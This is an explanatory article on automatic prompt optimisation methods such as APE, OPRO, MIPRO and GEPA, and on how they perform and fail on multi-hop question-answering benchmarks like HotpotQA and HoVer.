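# Automatic prompt optimisation for language-model agents, and where it fails in multi-hop reasoning

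## Agents, prompts and multi-hop questions

Automatic prompt optimisation methods try to improve an AI system by rewriting its instructions. A program, usually a second language model, proposes new wording, tries it on example tasks and keeps the versions that score better. The model that does the tasks does not change. Much of the research concerns systems that call a language model several times in a row, for instance to search an encyclopedia, read the results, search again and then answer.

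A language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. Its output depends on its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) and on the text it is given. The prompt is the part of that text that the system's builder writes in advance, consisting of instructions and sometimes a few worked examples. Changing the prompt can change the model's behaviour a great deal without the specialised hardware and level of access needed to change the weights. Commercial providers often don't give that access.

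Changing only the prompt can make a model perform much worse. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced an optimiser that rewrites prompts after reflecting on failed runs. In a side experiment, the optimiser had to find an instruction that lowered GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, while leaving the task itself intact. The model solved 76% of the problems with a plain prompt, but only 10% after the optimiser added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. The weights and the problems were the same in both cases. With the added trivia, most responses ended with the literal placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

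An *agent* is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as search and using the results to choose its next step. A *module* is one language-model call with its own prompt inside a larger system. A *pipeline* is a system whose modules run in a fixed order, each using earlier outputs. The *harness* is everything around the model: prompts, tools and the code that decides what runs next. A *run* (also called a "rollout" in papers) is one complete attempt at one task, scored at the end. A *trace* is the written record of a run.

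In an agent the model picks the next step, whereas in a pipeline the code determines it. The best-known multi-hop experiments use pipelines, so applying their results to agents that choose their own steps requires some care. These pipelines do resemble what companies deploy. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use, and 16 of them had set the sequence of tasks in advance.

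### The optimisation problem

Agrawal and colleagues give a formal statement that covers agents and pipelines alike. A system Φ has modules M₁, M₂ and so on, plus a control flow C, the code that decides which module runs when and passes outputs along. Each module has a prompt π and weights θ. Write Π for all the prompts together. A task is a pair (x, m), where x is the input and m is whatever the scorer needs, such as the correct answer. The metric μ compares the system's output with m and returns a number between 0 and 1. With the weights fixed, the problem is to find

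Π* = argmax over Π of E[ μ( Φ(x; Π), m ) ], using at most B runs.

The goal is to find the prompts with the highest expected score on tasks drawn from the same source as the examples, using no more than B runs in the search. Agrawal and colleagues also let the weights vary, to compare prompt optimisation with reinforcement learning, which changes weights. The limit on runs matters because every run uses model calls, tool calls and time. On one of their multi-hop benchmarks, GEPA used 6,871 runs with the small open model Qwen3 8B, while the reinforcement-learning baseline used 24,000.

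The formula cannot be solved exactly, for reasons that Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) list in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. Any string of text is a possible prompt, and the optimiser cannot use gradients, the numerical signals that guide ordinary neural-network training. Builders also tend to have few examples and can run the system only a few times. Finally, the metric scores only the final output, so when a system of four modules gets a question wrong, a score of 0 doesn't identify which of the four prompts caused the error.

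The expectation in the formula is over new tasks, and nobody can measure that directly. Researchers approximate it with three separate sets of examples.

- The **training set** is open to the optimiser in full, questions and answers included. It supplies the failures from which new prompts come.
- The **validation set** serves for choosing among candidates, the competing versions of the system's prompts. The optimiser may see each candidate's scores there, but not the questions.
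- The **test set** stays out of the search altogether and gives the figure that the researchers report.

Agrawal and colleagues used 150 training, 300 validation and 300 test examples for each of their two multi-hop benchmarks, and GEPA used most of its runs for validation. Their standing instruction to the model that rewrites prompts is to collect niche facts about the task from the training examples and put them in the new prompt. Some of those facts will help on any question of the same kind, but others are little more than answers to the training questions. The training score can't distinguish the two kinds, but the validation score mostly can. However, the winning candidate won partly because it suited those particular 300 validation questions, so its validation score overstates its performance, and only the test set gives a fair estimate.

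Commercial practice follows the same scheme. In Microsoft's (2026) guide to updating agents that already serve customers, the optimiser searches on training and validation data. Release then depends on a held-out suite of regression tests, which check that the new version has not broken anything that worked.

### Questions that need two searches

Answering a multi-hop question takes two or more linked facts from different documents, and each link is a hop. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of asking which team the player named MVP of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic plays for. The Wikipedia article on this basketball tournament names Buddy Hield as its most valuable player, and the article on Hield gives his team as the Sacramento Kings. The question never mentions Hield, so a search on its wording will probably find the tournament but not the player, and the system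 can only look him up once it has read the first article. Yang and colleagues call Hield the *bridge entity*.

HotpotQA contains 112,779 questions intended to require multi-hop reasoning. Crowd workers wrote them while looking at pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, and marked the sentences that support each answer. In a sample of 100 questions from the harder portion reserved for evaluation, 42 required identifying an intermediate entity to find the answer. Another 27 compared two things, such as whether two bands have the same number of members. Six needed only one paragraph. Two had no answer, so a perfect score is impossible.

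Of the two main types, bridge questions are harder to search for than comparison questions, and this difference matters for prompt optimisation. Yang and colleagues tested a neural model of the time in two settings. In the easier one it received ten paragraphs, including the two it needed; in the harder one it had to find those two in the whole of Wikipedia. On comparison questions the share of exactly correct answers fell only from 49% to 44%, because the question usually names both things and a single search can find them. On bridge questions it fell from 43% to 20%. Much of the difficulty of a bridge question therefore lies in finding the second document, which depends on writing a good second query.

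*HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) is a dataset of some 26,000 claims that a system must label as supported or not supported by Wikipedia. Workers wrote the claims from HotpotQA questions, then lengthened many of them by replacing a name with a description that takes another article to identify. In a claim about a racing driver and his Ford, for example, they replaced "Patrick Carpentier" with the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 season of CART, a racing series. Each claim needs two, three or four articles. A simple word-matching search on the claim, returning 100 documents, found all the needed articles for 80% of two-hop claims, 39% of three-hop claims and 15% of four-hop claims.

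### The standard pipeline

Agrawal and colleagues took their HoVer system from Tan, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *LangProBe*, a benchmark of language-model pipelines, and adapted it for HotpotQA. On the Hield question the adapted version would go like this:

1. The code searches Wikipedia with the question itself and gets back, among other passages, the article on the tournament.
2. The first module summarises what the passages contribute: the MVP was Buddy Hield.
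3. The second module reads the question and the summary and writes a new search query, perhaps "Buddy Hield current team".
4. The code runs that search and gets the article on Hield.
5. The third module summarises again, now with the team.
6. The fourth module writes the answer.

That makes four modules and four prompts to optimise. Before optimisation the prompts are close to empty. The whole instruction for step 3 was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." It includes no warning against rephrasing the original question, which would retrieve much the same passages as before. Early errors also tend to spread. Tan and colleagues read the traces of their weaker pipelines and found that wrong formats, factual errors and made-up content in one module carried over into the next.

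For HoVer, the last step is a further query and a third search instead of an answer, and the score depends on whether the system has retrieved the right articles. HoVer scores in this literature therefore measure retrieval and ignore the verdict on the claim, which was the point of the original benchmark. The pipelines also differ between papers. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) uses only two modules, a query writer and a summariser, which the code calls again at each of four hops, so each module's prompt has to serve every hop. That system may also return up to 100 passages. Because of these differences, HoVer figures from different papers are often not comparable.

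### What exact match counts as wrong

HotpotQA has two usual metrics. *Exact match* gives 1 if the system's answer is the same string as the reference answer and 0 otherwise, though scoring scripts commonly ignore capitals, punctuation and articles. *F1* gives partial credit for shared words. Agrawal and colleagues' HotpotQA scores are all whole multiples of a third of a point, as an all-or-nothing metric on 300 questions would produce.

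Exact match is strict about form. For a HotpotQA question whose reference answer is "King Edward II", a system that answers "Edward II" gets 0 under exact match and 0.8 under F1. A full sentence containing the right name also gets 0 under exact match, and so does "about 80 million" where the reference has "79.92 million". An answer can also be marked wrong because the facts have changed. HotpotQA uses a copy of Wikipedia from October 2017, and Hield left Sacramento in 2022, so a system with a newer encyclopedia could give a true answer and score 0. A lucky guess on a yes-or-no question, however, earns full marks.

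People also lose points under this strict matching. When Yang and colleagues scored one crowd worker's answers against those of at least three others, taking the closest match each time, the F1 was 91%. Because the matching is strict, an optimiser can raise the score just by telling the last module to give only the name, without improving search or reasoning.

### How widely people use it

Prompt optimisation is much more common in papers than in products. In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 9% of the 53 deployed agents whose builders answered the relevant question, or about five, used a prompt optimiser. Another 34% had prompts written by hand, and 45% had prompts that people drafted with a language model's help. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, one had explored automated optimisation. The 9% figure is often cited from *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative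 Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026), which gives it more broadly as the share of surveyed agents that used any automated optimisation. That paper also describes the 9% as including simple model-assisted prompt tuning, which can't be right, since the 45% is a separate group.

Five systems is a small number to generalise from. The survey ran from July to October 2025, and Pan and colleagues warn against reading its figures as fixed estimates of prevalence. Respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own professional networks. Four of the researchers (Lakshya Agrawal, Koushik Sen, Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia) also worked on GEPA, so any skew may well be towards people who had heard of tools like it.

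Nie and colleagues attribute the low uptake to the set-up, because an engineer has to make several consequential choices with little guidance before the optimiser starts. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said they wanted methods that they could control and interpret, and that let them iterate quickly. The interviews also suggest a simpler obstacle, since 15 of the 20 teams had no benchmark set for their agent and relied on user feedback, live comparisons and monitoring. Without scored examples there is no μ to maximise, so the formal problem above can't be posed.

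Vendors have since begun to build the method into their products. Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building and hosting agents, includes an optimiser that proposes new instructions, tool descriptions and model choices, and for some agents new "skills". The user picks a baseline version, a dataset and evaluation criteria, then compares the candidates' scores with the baseline. Microsoft's *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)* (2026), last updated in August, advises against using it for production workloads. The optimiser was still in preview in late November, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026), although the companion feature that finds recurring failures in traces had reached general release. Microsoft added new functions to the optimiser that month, also in preview. Brady (2026), in *What's new in Microsoft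 Foundry*, stresses that it never changes a production agent automatically. A person decides which changes go into the next version.

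## Prompt search guided by scores alone

The first optimisers that used a language model to write prompts gave it at most the scores of earlier prompts, and no information about how the runs had gone. Researchers built most of these methods between 2022 and 2024. Many newer optimisers also read the traces of failed runs, but the older methods are still common baselines. In this section, the *proposer* is the model that writes new prompts, and the *task model* is the model that uses them to do the task.

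### APE: write many prompts and keep the best

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which needs solved examples but no starting instruction. APE gives a language model, the proposer, a few inputs with their correct outputs and prompts it for an instruction that could have produced those outputs. Repeating the request gives a pool of different candidate instructions, 50 by default.

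The search then tests every instruction with the task model on a small random batch of training examples. It discards those that score below a threshold and tests the rest on a fresh batch. It scores only the few that remain at the end on the whole training set, then picks the one with the highest score. This filtering saves money because most bad instructions fail early.

Zhou and colleagues tested APE with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, on 24 short language tasks such as making a noun plural. APE's instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks and on 17 of 21 harder ones. The researchers also tried a loop in which the proposer wrote variants of the best instructions. The pool of instructions improved overall for about three rounds, but the top instruction tended to stay the same, so APE omits the loop by default.

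### OPRO: show the proposer its past scores

Optimization by PROmpting, or OPRO, does iterate. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, gave the proposer a text with three parts at every step:

- the 20 best prompts so far with their scores, worst first
- three example problems with their correct answers
- a request for a new prompt that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible

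The proposer writes eight new prompts per step. The task model tries each on a fixed sample of training problems, and the code adds the prompts and their scores to the list. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the sample was 3.5% of the training set, or about 260 problems. A full search of 200 steps could therefore need about 400,000 answers from the task model.

Most of the gain came early. The search started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5%. It reached 78.2% at step 6 with "Let's do the math!" and 80.2% at step 107 with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". The best-known hand-written prompt, "Let's think step by step", scored 71.8% on the test set.

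The search found worse prompts when Yang, Wang and colleagues hid the scores but kept the prompts in order. Listing the best prompt last also worked better than listing it first, probably because language models tend to imitate text near the end of their input. When the proposer generated 50 prompts at once, with no history, none of them beat the starting prompt on GSM8K. This may still be consistent with the APE result, because Zhou and colleagues had expected iteration to help most on tasks where a good first batch is hard to get.

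A proposer that works from scores relies on similar wordings scoring similarly, and often they don't. On GSM8K, with Google's PaLM 2-L as the task model, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" 60.5%. A prompt that merged the two scored 49.4%. Scores don't carry over well between models either. APE found a longer step-by-step prompt that raised InstructGPT's GSM8K score from 40.7% to 43.0%, but the same prompt scored 58.8% with PaLM 2-L, 13 points below "Let's think step by step".

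The method also depends on a capable proposer. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) repeated the procedure with Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and with Gemini Pro, and reported that small models are limited as optimisers.

### One round on two-hop questions

In this example, an OPRO-style optimiser rewrites the instruction for the module that writes the second search query in the previous section's four-module HotpotQA pipeline. It scores each version by exact match on 50 training questions. The instructions and numbers are invented.

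| Instruction for the query writer | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Write a search query. | 16 of 50 | 32 |
| Write a search query that answers the question. | 18 of 50 | 36 |
| Read the summary and write a search query. | 21 of 50 | 42 |
| Use the summary to write a short search query. | 23 of 50 | 46 |

The proposer gets the instructions, their scores and three example questions with answers. The two best instructions mention the summary, and the best also asks for a short query, so the proposer might suggest "Use the names in the summary to write a short search query" and "Write a very short query from the summary". The code runs the whole pipeline on the same 50 questions with each new instruction. If the first gets 26 answers right and the second gets 20, they score 52 and 40. A list with room for four would then drop the instructions that scored 32 and 36, and the next round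 would start from those that scored 40, 42, 46 and 52.

That round went well only because the proposer guessed correctly from the wording. With the prompt that scored 46, the pipeline got 27 questions wrong, including the one about Buddy Hield. The second query for that question was "2015 Diamond Head Classic MVP team", but the search returned the article on the tournament again, so the last module had no team to report and the run scored 0. In another run that scored 0, both searches found the right articles, but the last module wrote "Edward II" where the reference answer was "King Edward II".

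A total of 46 could result from 27 bad queries, 27 badly phrased answers, or any mixture of the two. If all the failures came from badly phrased answers, a better query instruction would improve the score very little, but the optimiser would keep rewriting it until the budget ran out.

Showing the proposer the failed questions doesn't solve this. Yang, Wang and colleagues used them in place of random examples and got similar results. They concluded that the error cases alone were not enough for the proposer to identify the cause of the wrong answer. Each of their examples contains only a question and its correct answer, so the proposer does not receive the failed attempt.

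Rewriting several modules at once makes the problem worse. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues extended OPRO to pipelines by giving each module its own history and recording the whole system's score in each one. Suppose a new query instruction fixes five searches while a new answer instruction turns five correct short answers into full sentences. The total stays at 46, so the optimiser records 46 for both the helpful and the harmful instruction.

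With Llama 3 8B as the task model, this version of OPRO, which had only its original components, scored about the same as no optimisation on multi-hop tasks. It scored 36.0% on HotpotQA against 36.1% with no optimisation, and 25.7% on HoVer against 25.3%. When the proposer also received information about the dataset and the pipeline, the scores rose to 39.0% on HotpotQA and 32.5% on HoVer. Both versions had the same kind of score history, so the gain came from the added information.

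### EvoPrompt and PromptBreeder: prompts as a population

Other researchers borrowed from evolutionary algorithms, which maintain a population of candidate solutions, create new ones from them and keep the better ones. *Crossover* combines two candidates, and *mutation* changes one. Applying these operations to a prompt word by word would produce gibberish, so *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to perform both.

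In their genetic version, the code draws two parents from a population of N prompts, choosing prompt i with probability sᵢ / Σsⱼ, its share of the total score. The proposer merges the parents and then alters the result. From the last two rows of the table above, it might merge the prompts into "Read the summary and write a short query", then alter that to "Study the summary, then write a brief query". After the proposer has made N new prompts, the code keeps the N best of the old and new prompts combined.

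The draw favours good prompts only slightly. With scores of 32, 36, 42 and 46, the best prompt has a 29% chance of being picked and the worst has 21%. When Guo and colleagues tested this rule on two tasks, it averaged 48.2, compared with 47.5 for picking parents at random. Most of the pressure towards better prompts must therefore come from the cut at the end of each round.

Their other version imitates differential evolution, a method for numerical problems that builds a new point as y = a + F(b − c), where a, b and c are existing points and F is a scaling factor. For prompts, the proposer finds where two prompts differ, rewrites only those parts, combines them with the best prompt so far, and then combines the result with a fourth prompt. The new prompt replaces the fourth if it scores higher. Leaving the shared wording alone seems to matter, since accuracy on one classification task fell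 from 75.6% to 69.9% when the proposer could change everything. Across seven classification tasks with Alpaca 7B, a small open model, the genetic version averaged 76.3% and the differential one 77.1%, against 73.8% for APE and 71.1% for hand-written instructions.

The proposer in EvoPrompt gets only prompts, with no examples of the task. When Yang, Wang and colleagues started EvoPrompt from two generic prompts on GSM8K, accuracy fell. On another benchmark, with task-specific starting prompts, the differential-evolution version found improvements. The researchers were testing a rival to their own method, but the lack of examples is a plausible explanation for the drop, since a prompt like "Here is the answer" doesn't indicate that the task is arithmetic.

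Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, let the mutation instructions evolve as well. Each of the 50 members of the population holds two task prompts, which the task model applies one after the other, and one mutation prompt, such as "Make a variant of the prompt." A generation goes like this:

1. The code pairs off the members at random and scores each on 100 random training questions.
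2. In each pair, a mutated copy of the winner overwrites the loser.
3. One of nine operators, picked at random, makes the mutation. Some rewrite the task prompt directly. Two others first have the proposer write a new mutation prompt and then apply it to the task prompt.
4. With a 10% chance, a task prompt from another member replaces the new one.

A mutation prompt therefore tends to survive if the task prompts it produces do well. PromptBreeder reached 83.9% on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, against OPRO's 80.2%, though it runs two prompts per question and OPRO runs one. The winning prompt was the single word "SOLUTION". Reasoning about the task seems unlikely to lead to such a prompt, so blind variation may work as well as any other strategy for finding one.

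The PromptBreeder and OPRO teams, both at Google DeepMind, disagreed about whether a proposer can use scores. The PromptBreeder team found in early trials that the proposer failed to interpret them and copied old prompts, so one of the team's operators shows it the population without scores. Both teams agreed that the proposer favours the last item in a list. Another PromptBreeder operator lists prompts from worst to best but labels the list best to worst, because the false label made the new prompts more varied.

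### MIPROv2: choosing combinations for several modules

APE, OPRO, EvoPrompt and PromptBreeder all work on one instruction, or on two that run in a fixed sequence. MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong and colleagues designed for pipelines, splits the work between a proposer that writes candidate texts and a statistical model that decides which to combine. Its successor MIPROv2 is part of DSPy, an open-source framework for building such pipelines. MIPRO works in three stages:

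1. **Collect worked examples.** The code runs the unoptimised pipeline on training questions and keeps the runs whose final answer scores well. From each of those runs, what every module received and produced becomes a possible example for that module's prompt.
2. **Write instructions.** For each module, the proposer gets a summary of the dataset, a summary of the pipeline's code and some of the worked examples, and writes several candidate instructions.
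3. **Search the combinations.** Each trial picks one instruction and one set of examples for every module and scores the whole pipeline on a small random batch. At intervals, the combination with the best average so far runs on the full training set. The best fully tested one wins.

The third stage has too many combinations to test them all. Ten instructions and ten example sets for each of four modules, for example, give 100 million combinations, while a budget allows perhaps a few hundred trials. MIPRO therefore uses a *surrogate*, a statistical model that predicts a combination's score from earlier trials with little computation. Its surrogate, the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, divides past trials into better and worse ones and favours choices that are more common among the better ones. If a query instruction keeps appearing in good trials whatever prompts the other modules use, the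 surrogate will pick it more often. This is a form of credit assignment (deciding which module caused a result) that uses only final scores.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested three multi-hop tasks with Llama 3 8B. The figures below are test scores in per cent. The columns for instructions alone and examples alone give the scores of the best method of each kind that they tried, and the last column gives MIPRO's scores.

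| Task | No optimisation | Instructions only | Worked examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 39.3 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| HoVer | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.6 | 39.0 |
| HotpotQA with rules on answer format | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |

On ordinary HotpotQA, nearly all of the gain came from worked examples. An example from a successful run includes a second query that led to the right article, which gives the model more information than an instruction to write a good query. Instructions helped more where the correct form of the answer depended on whether it was a person, a date or a place, because a few examples can't cover all the rules.

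The evidence for the surrogate itself is weaker. With instructions only, MIPRO got 36.8% on HotpotQA and 33.1% on HoVer, while the extended OPRO, which credits every module with the same score, got 39.0% and 32.5%. MIPRO also can't improve its instructions once the search has begun, since the surrogate only chooses among existing texts. MIPRO reads the traces of successful runs, but it uses only the low scores from failed ones.

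### AutoPDL: searching over patterns too

The methods described so far change the wording of prompts but not the structure of the system. AutoPDL, by Spiess, Vaziri and colleagues (2025), also searches over four prompting patterns. In the first two, the model either answers directly or reasons in writing first (chain of thought). In ReWOO, it plans all its tool calls at once and answers when it has the results. In ReAct, the only one of the four that is fully an agent, the model alternates between reasoning, making one tool call and reading the result until it decides to finish.

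A candidate consists of a pattern, an instruction and usually some worked examples. The code draws 100 candidates from the available options, with no model writing new text. It then tests them by *successive halving*, which scores all 100 on 16 questions, keeps the better half, doubles the number of questions and repeats. Each round takes about 1,600 runs, so getting down to one candidate takes roughly 10,000. Scoring all 100 on a full validation set of 1,024 questions would take 102,400 runs.

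The best pattern depended on both the model and the task. For checking claims against Wikipedia, ReWOO was best for four of the seven models and chain of thought for the other three. On GSM8K, neither of the tool-using patterns, ReWOO and ReAct, was best for any model. On programming problems, ReAct was best for three. In 7 of the 21 pairings of model and task, answering directly with no examples was best.

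The largest gain, from 6.5% to 75.4%, came from an IBM Granite model on the claim-checking task. Each answer is true or false, so guessing would get about half right, but the scorer also marks a reply wrong unless its last line contains exactly one of those two words. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from formatting answers correctly.

### After 2024

In July 2025 Agrawal and colleagues called MIPROv2 the leading prompt optimiser and reported that GEPA, which reads failed runs, outscored it by over 10%. In April 2026 *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, compared APE, OPRO, EvoPrompt, PromptBreeder and two other methods on equal budgets, and 49% of the 72 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lower than the unoptimised prompt. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) still treats OPRO as the representative method for solving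 numerical problems with language models, and attributes the limits of such solvers to failure to grasp the structure of the problem and errors in carrying out the steps.

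## Prompt rewriting by reflection on failed runs

The trace of a failed run usually shows whether the failure came from a bad search query or a badly phrased answer, which the pipeline's score doesn't. Reflective optimisers therefore give the traces of a few runs to a language model, called the *reflection model*, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt to prevent it. The reflection model also gets *textual feedback*, a written comment on the result. This may come from a program, for example as an error message or a list of articles that the search missed, or from another language model acting as a critic.

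The Buddy Hield run in the previous section scored 0. Its trace would show that the summary already named Hield, but the next module still searched for "2015 Diamond Head Classic MVP team". A person can tell from those two lines which instruction to change, and current language models usually can too.

### TextGrad: criticism passed backwards

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) bases reflection on the way neural networks learn. Training a network computes gradients by working backwards from the error in the output. TextGrad also works backwards from the output, but passes along written criticism instead of numbers.

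Their simplest example has two model calls. One answers a question using the prompt, and the other evaluates the answer. To improve the prompt, TextGrad makes three more calls:

1. A model reads the answer and its evaluation, and writes how the answer should change.
2. A model reads the prompt, the question, the answer and that criticism, and writes how the prompt should change.
3. A model rewrites the prompt to take in the criticism.

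In a longer pipeline, the criticism passes back one link at a time, which takes at most one extra call per link. An output used by several later modules receives criticism from all of them. On one reasoning task that involved counting items, the method raised accuracy from 77.8% to 91.9%. The starting prompt asked the model to think step by step, and the new one told it to list each item with its quantity, add up the list and double-check the total.

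If textual gradients work like the gradients used to train neural networks, training on wrong answers should make a prompt worse. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operators. They replaced the correct answers in the training feedback with false ones and found no significant fall in accuracy. They also replaced the backward chain with a single request for a better prompt. The chain did better on the lying puzzles when the optimiser adopted every new prompt without checking it, but the other comparisons showed no significant difference.

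Melcer and colleagues think the feedback mostly teaches general habits, such as reasoning in writing, not giving up with "unknown", and keeping the answer within the length limit. A model can learn those habits from a run whatever the answer key contains. But their experiment could reliably detect only large effects, and each task used a single prompt. Multi-hop pipelines leave more room for specific lessons, because their near-empty seed prompts omit even the purpose of a module's query.

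### GEPA's loop

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) uses one reflection call to rewrite one module's prompt, without the backward chain. The rest of the method is for choosing which prompts to rewrite and which to keep. The user supplies the pipeline with its seed prompts, training and validation sets, a budget of runs, and a *feedback function* that returns text along with the score.

For HotpotQA, Agrawal and colleagues wrote a feedback function that lists, after each search, the needed articles the pipeline has not yet found. For an instruction-following task, the feedback lists which of the user's constraints the response met and which it broke.

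GEPA first runs the seed prompts on every validation question and records each score. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a candidate from the pool, using the selection rule described below.
2. Pick one of its modules, taking the modules in rotation.
3. Run the whole pipeline on three random training questions, and save what the chosen module received, reasoned and produced, together with the scores and feedback.
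4. Give the reflection model the module's current prompt and those three records, and ask for a new prompt.
5. Put the new prompt into a copy of the candidate, the *child*, and run the child on the same three questions.
6. Discard the child unless its average score is higher than its parent's. If it is higher, add the child to the pool, run it on the whole validation set and record its score on each question.

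When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score. The seed stays in the pool, so GEPA returns it if no child scores higher.

Suppose the three questions in step 3 include the one about Hield, and the module being updated is the one that writes the second query. The reflection model receives the question, the summary that names Hield, the query that left him out, and feedback that the search still hasn't found the article "Buddy Hield". It might add an instruction to search for the person or thing identified in the summary instead of repeating the question. If the child then answers two of the three questions correctly where its parent answered one, it goes on to the validation set. For the run that answered "Edward II" instead of "King Edward II", the feedback would list no missing articles, so the reflection model would have no reason to attribute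 the error to the query.

The method for choosing which module to rewrite is cruder than the reflection. If four modules are taken in rotation, each gets a quarter of the rewrites, even if nearly all the failures come from one. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) applies the same loop to multi-agent systems, rewriting agents' prompts instead of modules' prompts, and keeps the rotation and the batch of three examples.

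Because each child starts from its parent's prompt, lessons add up over a search. The reflection model has to record niche facts and any strategy in the runs that would work more generally, which can make the prompt much longer. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for an agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. The added text was named lessons for individual tasks.

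Step 6 is why validation takes most of the runs. A proposal needs six runs, three for the parent and three for the child, but a child that passes needs another 300 on the HotpotQA validation set. After the seed's own validation, the budget of 6,871 runs allows at most 21 accepted children. GEPA reached its best prompts after 79 to 737 training runs, depending on the task. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a smaller or changing validation set would avoid most of the validation runs.

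Three questions are also a weak test of a child. With an all-or-nothing metric, the average score can take only four values, so a weak child may pass by luck and a good one may be rejected. Validation later identifies the weak child, but GEPA never retests a good child it has rejected.

### Choosing which candidate to rewrite

The obvious choice in step 1 is the candidate with the highest average. Agrawal and colleagues describe TextGrad as working this way, and they argue that it often leaves the search stuck. GEPA instead looks at the scores on individual validation questions. Suppose there are five such questions and three candidates:

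| Candidate | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

GEPA finds the best score on each question and records every candidate that achieves it. A and C tie for best on questions 1 and 2, A alone is best on 3, and B alone is best on 4. All three tie on question 5 with a score of 0.

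It then removes any candidate that another one *dominates*, meaning the other scores at least as well on every question and better on at least one. A dominates C but not B, because B solves question 4 and A doesn't. The remaining candidates, A and B, form the Pareto front.

Finally, GEPA picks A or B at random, with probability proportional to the number of questions on which each leads or ties. A leads or ties on four (questions 1, 2, 3 and 5) and B on two (questions 4 and 5), so GEPA picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3.

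A greedy search would pick A every time. A beam search keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring candidates, so with room for two it would keep A and C and drop B, even though only B can solve question 4 and C can't solve any question that A can't. B's prompt may contain an instruction that A lacks, and a rewrite of B could keep that instruction while fixing B's failures on the other questions.

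Question 5 adds one to both totals although no candidate solved it, and without it the odds would be 3/4 to 1/4. Questions that every candidate on the front solves also even out the odds. On a benchmark with many very hard or very easy questions, GEPA therefore spreads its attempts more evenly across the front, and weak specialists get a larger share.

Agrawal and colleagues compared the three selection rules using Qwen3 8B on four tasks, keeping the rest of GEPA the same. The beam search kept four candidates.

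| Selection rule | Average score | Gain over seed |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts | 48.84 | |
| Greedy | 54.89 | +6.05 |
| Beam search | 53.95 | +5.11 |
| Pareto | 61.28 | +12.44 |

Pareto selection produced twice the gain of greedy selection. In one illustrated greedy search, the first rewrite helped, but the search then spent the rest of its budget trying to improve on that rewrite, without success. On the instruction-following task, greedy selection finished with 30.44%, below the seed prompts' 36.90%.

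### Results on six tasks

The main experiments cover six tasks, of which HotpotQA and HoVer are multi-hop. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math are mathematics problems, each solved with a single prompt. IFBench tests whether a response obeys exact constraints, such as using a word at least three times. In PUPA, a trusted model has to get help from an untrusted one without passing on the user's personal details.

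GEPA was compared with MIPROv2 and, on Qwen3 8B, with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that runs the model on the same question several times and adjusts its weights to make the better runs more likely. GRPO training took 500 steps, with twelve runs on each of four questions per step, for a total of 24,000 runs. The table gives the average test score over the six tasks.

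| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts | 45.23 | 53.03 |
| GRPO | 48.91 | not possible |
| MIPROv2 | 47.84 | 58.67 |
| TextGrad | not tested | 59.14 |
| GEPA | 54.85 | 65.22 |
| GEPA with merging | 52.40 | 66.36 |

GEPA had the highest average score with both models. HotpotQA and HoVer supplied nearly two thirds of its gain with Qwen3 8B and half of it with GPT-4.1 Mini. The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B scored 62.03 when used unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini, higher than the prompts MIPROv2 and TextGrad optimised specifically for that model. GEPA's prompts were also up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which contain worked examples.

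In the version published at ICLR 2026, Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beats MIPROv2 by more than 10 percentage points. This is true of some individual tasks, but GEPA's average lead across the six tasks is 7.0 points with Qwen3 8B and 6.6 with GPT-4.1 Mini. The claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. GEPA used 3,593 runs in total on that task and an average of 3,936 across all six, about a sixth of what GRPO used. The 100 to 500 evaluations advertised in GEPA's code repository are far below the numbers used in these experiments.

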